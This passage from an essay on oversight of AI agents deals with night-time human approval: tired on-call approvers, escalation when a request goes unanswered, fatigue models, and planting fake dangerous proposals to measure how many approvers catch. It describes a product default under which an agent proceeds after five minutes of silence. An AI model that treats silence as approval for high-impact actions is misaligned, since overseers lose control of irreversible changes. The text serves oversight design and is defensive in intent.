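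Temporary fixes are useful because they make waiting cheaper. In the earlier example, waiting from 3 a.m. to 8 a.m. for a rested colleague was worth $1,000. If an outage costs $1,000 an hour, those five hours cost $5,000, so the engineer should decide sooner. If showing customers a saved copy of the site cuts the loss to $100 an hour, the wait costs only $500 and is worth it. Someone should choose and test these fixes during the day, so that the engineer only has to pick one from a short list.

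An agent could make some fixes without approval. LeadDev's *Orchestrate a team of agents to reduce on-call burden* (2026) suggests letting an agent clean up a full disk at 3 a.m. but having it wait for approval before it switches a main production database to a standby. Deleting files is irreversible, though, so the clean-up is safe only if someone has already listed the files that the agent may delete.

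Is it better to ask two people, or to pass the decision to one rested person? Suppose that a newly woken engineer misses 78% of dangerous actions and a rested colleague misses 60%. If both must approve and their misses are unrelated, the share that gets past both is:

0.78 × 0.60 = 0.47

Together they would catch 53%, compared with 40% for the colleague alone. The real gain is probably smaller, because a dangerous action that looks safe to one person will often look safe to the other. Anthropic's testers, for example, did worse than usual on the dangerous commands that its automated check had missed. Passing the decision to the colleague therefore provides much of the benefit of having both review it, and lets the first engineer go back to sleep, if the colleague gets a proper handover.

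If no suitable colleague is awake, an irreversible and urgent action needs approval from both on-call engineers, who should have half an hour to wake up first if the company can wait that long. Each should answer without seeing the other's decision, because otherwise the second engineer may go along with the first.

### What should happen when nobody answers?

Silence should never count as approval for an action that needed a person's judgement, but some products allow it. On HiveMQ's platform, a new agent doesn't ask for approval until someone configures it to. If a request then goes unanswered, by default the agent waits five minutes and goes ahead.

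For high-impact actions, such as deleting records, HiveMQ recommends that the agent cancel the action if nobody replies. For overnight work, it suggests notifying someone on call or running the agent only during staffed hours. Its third option is for the agent to wait briefly and then go ahead, which only delays the action if everyone is asleep. HiveMQ says this option is suitable only for actions that are acceptable to run without approval.

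AWS advises sending unanswered requests to a second reviewer or a manager, and otherwise falling back on a safe default, typically blocking the action. Google's teams often have a secondary engineer to take pages that the first one misses, and typically expect a response within five minutes for services that customers use directly. A company could combine these ideas for urgent requests:

| Minutes after the request | What the system does |
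|---|---|
| 0 | Pages the on-call engineer |
| 5 | Pages the secondary engineer |
| 15 | Contacts a colleague in another time zone or a manager |
| 30 | Applies the default that the company chose for this action |

Acknowledging the page should stop the escalation for a while but shouldn't approve anything. Requests that can wait should join the morning queue without paging anyone.

Blocking the action is usually the right default, but not always. In one of HiveMQ's sample configurations, an agent asks to stop a production line that has failed quality checks. If nobody replies within ten minutes, the agent cancels the request and the line keeps running. The company may prefer the agent to take an action that limits damage without approval, as long as an unnecessary stop would cost less than letting the fault continue. Someone has to make that choice for each type of action, preferably during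 the day.

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends letting agents take medium-risk actions and notify someone afterwards. Overnight, the notification could sit unread for hours, so a company should hold some of these actions until morning too.

Held requests should also expire. By 8 a.m., another engineer may have fixed the fault or changed the system the agent was going to alter. The agent should check the situation again and submit a new request, so that nobody approves a plan based on conditions at 3 a.m.

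### Can software tell who is too tired?

Some industries use mathematical models to predict fatigue from people's sleep and working hours. These models are useful for comparing rotas, but they are much less reliable for deciding whether a particular engineer can approve a change.

The basic two-process model would badly overestimate the alertness of an on-call engineer who has just woken, because neither of its equations includes sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking. Ten seconds after a pager goes off at 3 a.m., the model would rate an engineer who had been asleep since 11 p.m. as far better rested than a day worker who had stayed up. Some later models include sleep inertia.

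The answer also depends on when the engineer fell asleep, which the company may not know. If the engineer went to bed at 11 p.m. but lay awake until 1 a.m., the sleep pressure at 3 a.m. would be 0.44 instead of 0.26. Because people differ so much in how well they cope with lost sleep, even perfect sleep records would predict only how an average person performs.

Suppose 20 of every 100 night-time approvers are badly impaired, and a model flags 80% of them and 20% of the others. It would flag 16 impaired approvers and 16 unimpaired ones, so half of those it stopped would be fit to decide. It would also miss four impaired approvers.

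A company could instead watch how people review requests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests checking whether approvers spend less time on each request or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. Either change could be a warning sign, but these measures can mislead. The radiologists who read X-rays after a night shift took longer overall and were still less accurate. And if engineers learn that the company counts how many logs they open, they may open logs without reading them.

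The paper calls this kind of monitoring workplace surveillance and warns that employers could reuse the data to judge people's performance. Besides being unfair, that could make the data worse. An engineer who fears a bad rating might refuse anything doubtful, which would raise the catch rate but leave safe repairs undone.

It also suggests giving approvers a break when they miss a planted error. But an engineer who normally catches 60% of dangerous actions misses the other 40%, so a single miss reveals very little. Even ten tests aren't enough to judge one person. Someone who still catches 60% would catch four or fewer of the ten 17% of the time, and someone who has dropped to 45% would catch six or more 26% of the time.

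Combining the whole team's results is more accurate and more private than scoring each person. The company can learn how much worse approvals are at 3 a.m. without giving managers individual scores. For individual requests, it can use the approver's shift times and how long ago they were paged.

### Testing the policy with harmless proposals

The simplest test is to mix fake proposals with an agent's real ones at random hours and compare how often approvers catch them at different times of day. The fake proposals look dangerous, but approving one does nothing. The system reveals the test as soon as the approver answers, so that nobody spends the night worrying about it.

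The company should write all the proposals beforehand and assign them to hours at random, so that the night-time ones are no harder on average than the daytime ones. It should also include safe proposals that resemble the dangerous ones, because otherwise an approver who refused everything at night would appear to be doing an excellent job.

Tests have to be rare, because people who expect a test check more carefully. Staff should know that tests happen, but not when. They also need a rule to treat every request as real, since an engineer who assumes an alarming proposal is a test may approve a real one.

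For 80% power and a 5% significance level, the number of tests needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates. Detecting a fall from 60% by day to 45% at night takes 7.84 × 0.4875 / 0.0225, or about 170 tests in each group. The earlier estimates imply a fall of about this size for a day worker who has been up for 20 hours. With one dangerous test per night shift, collecting the night-time results would take nearly six months.

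The formula assumes that the tests are independent, but ten tests of one engineer provide less information than one test of each of ten engineers. The usual correction multiplies n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tests per person and ρ is how strongly one person's results resemble each other. With ten tests each and a ρ of 0.1, the company would need about 320 tests per group. Testing the same people by day and by night offsets some of this increase, because each person's night results can be compared with their own day results.

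On-call engineers are harder to test because the test itself would wake them. Collecting 170 results from 17 engineers would mean waking each of them ten times. Adding fake proposals to real incidents avoids that, but it could distract someone during an outage. Paid, voluntary drills are probably the best option. Google holds an annual disaster exercise that lasts several days, and a company could schedule part of a similar exercise at night. Volunteers who know a drill is coming may sleep badly or be unusually careful, so the results would still be approximate.

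The same method can compare answering immediately with waiting 30 minutes. On randomly chosen drill nights, half of the engineers could follow each policy. If the wait raised the catch rate from 22% to 34%, as estimated earlier for a careful approver, about 215 tests in each group would be enough to detect the difference. The company should also plant tests in the morning queue, to check that the people who review held requests at 8 a.m. catch more than approvers do at night.
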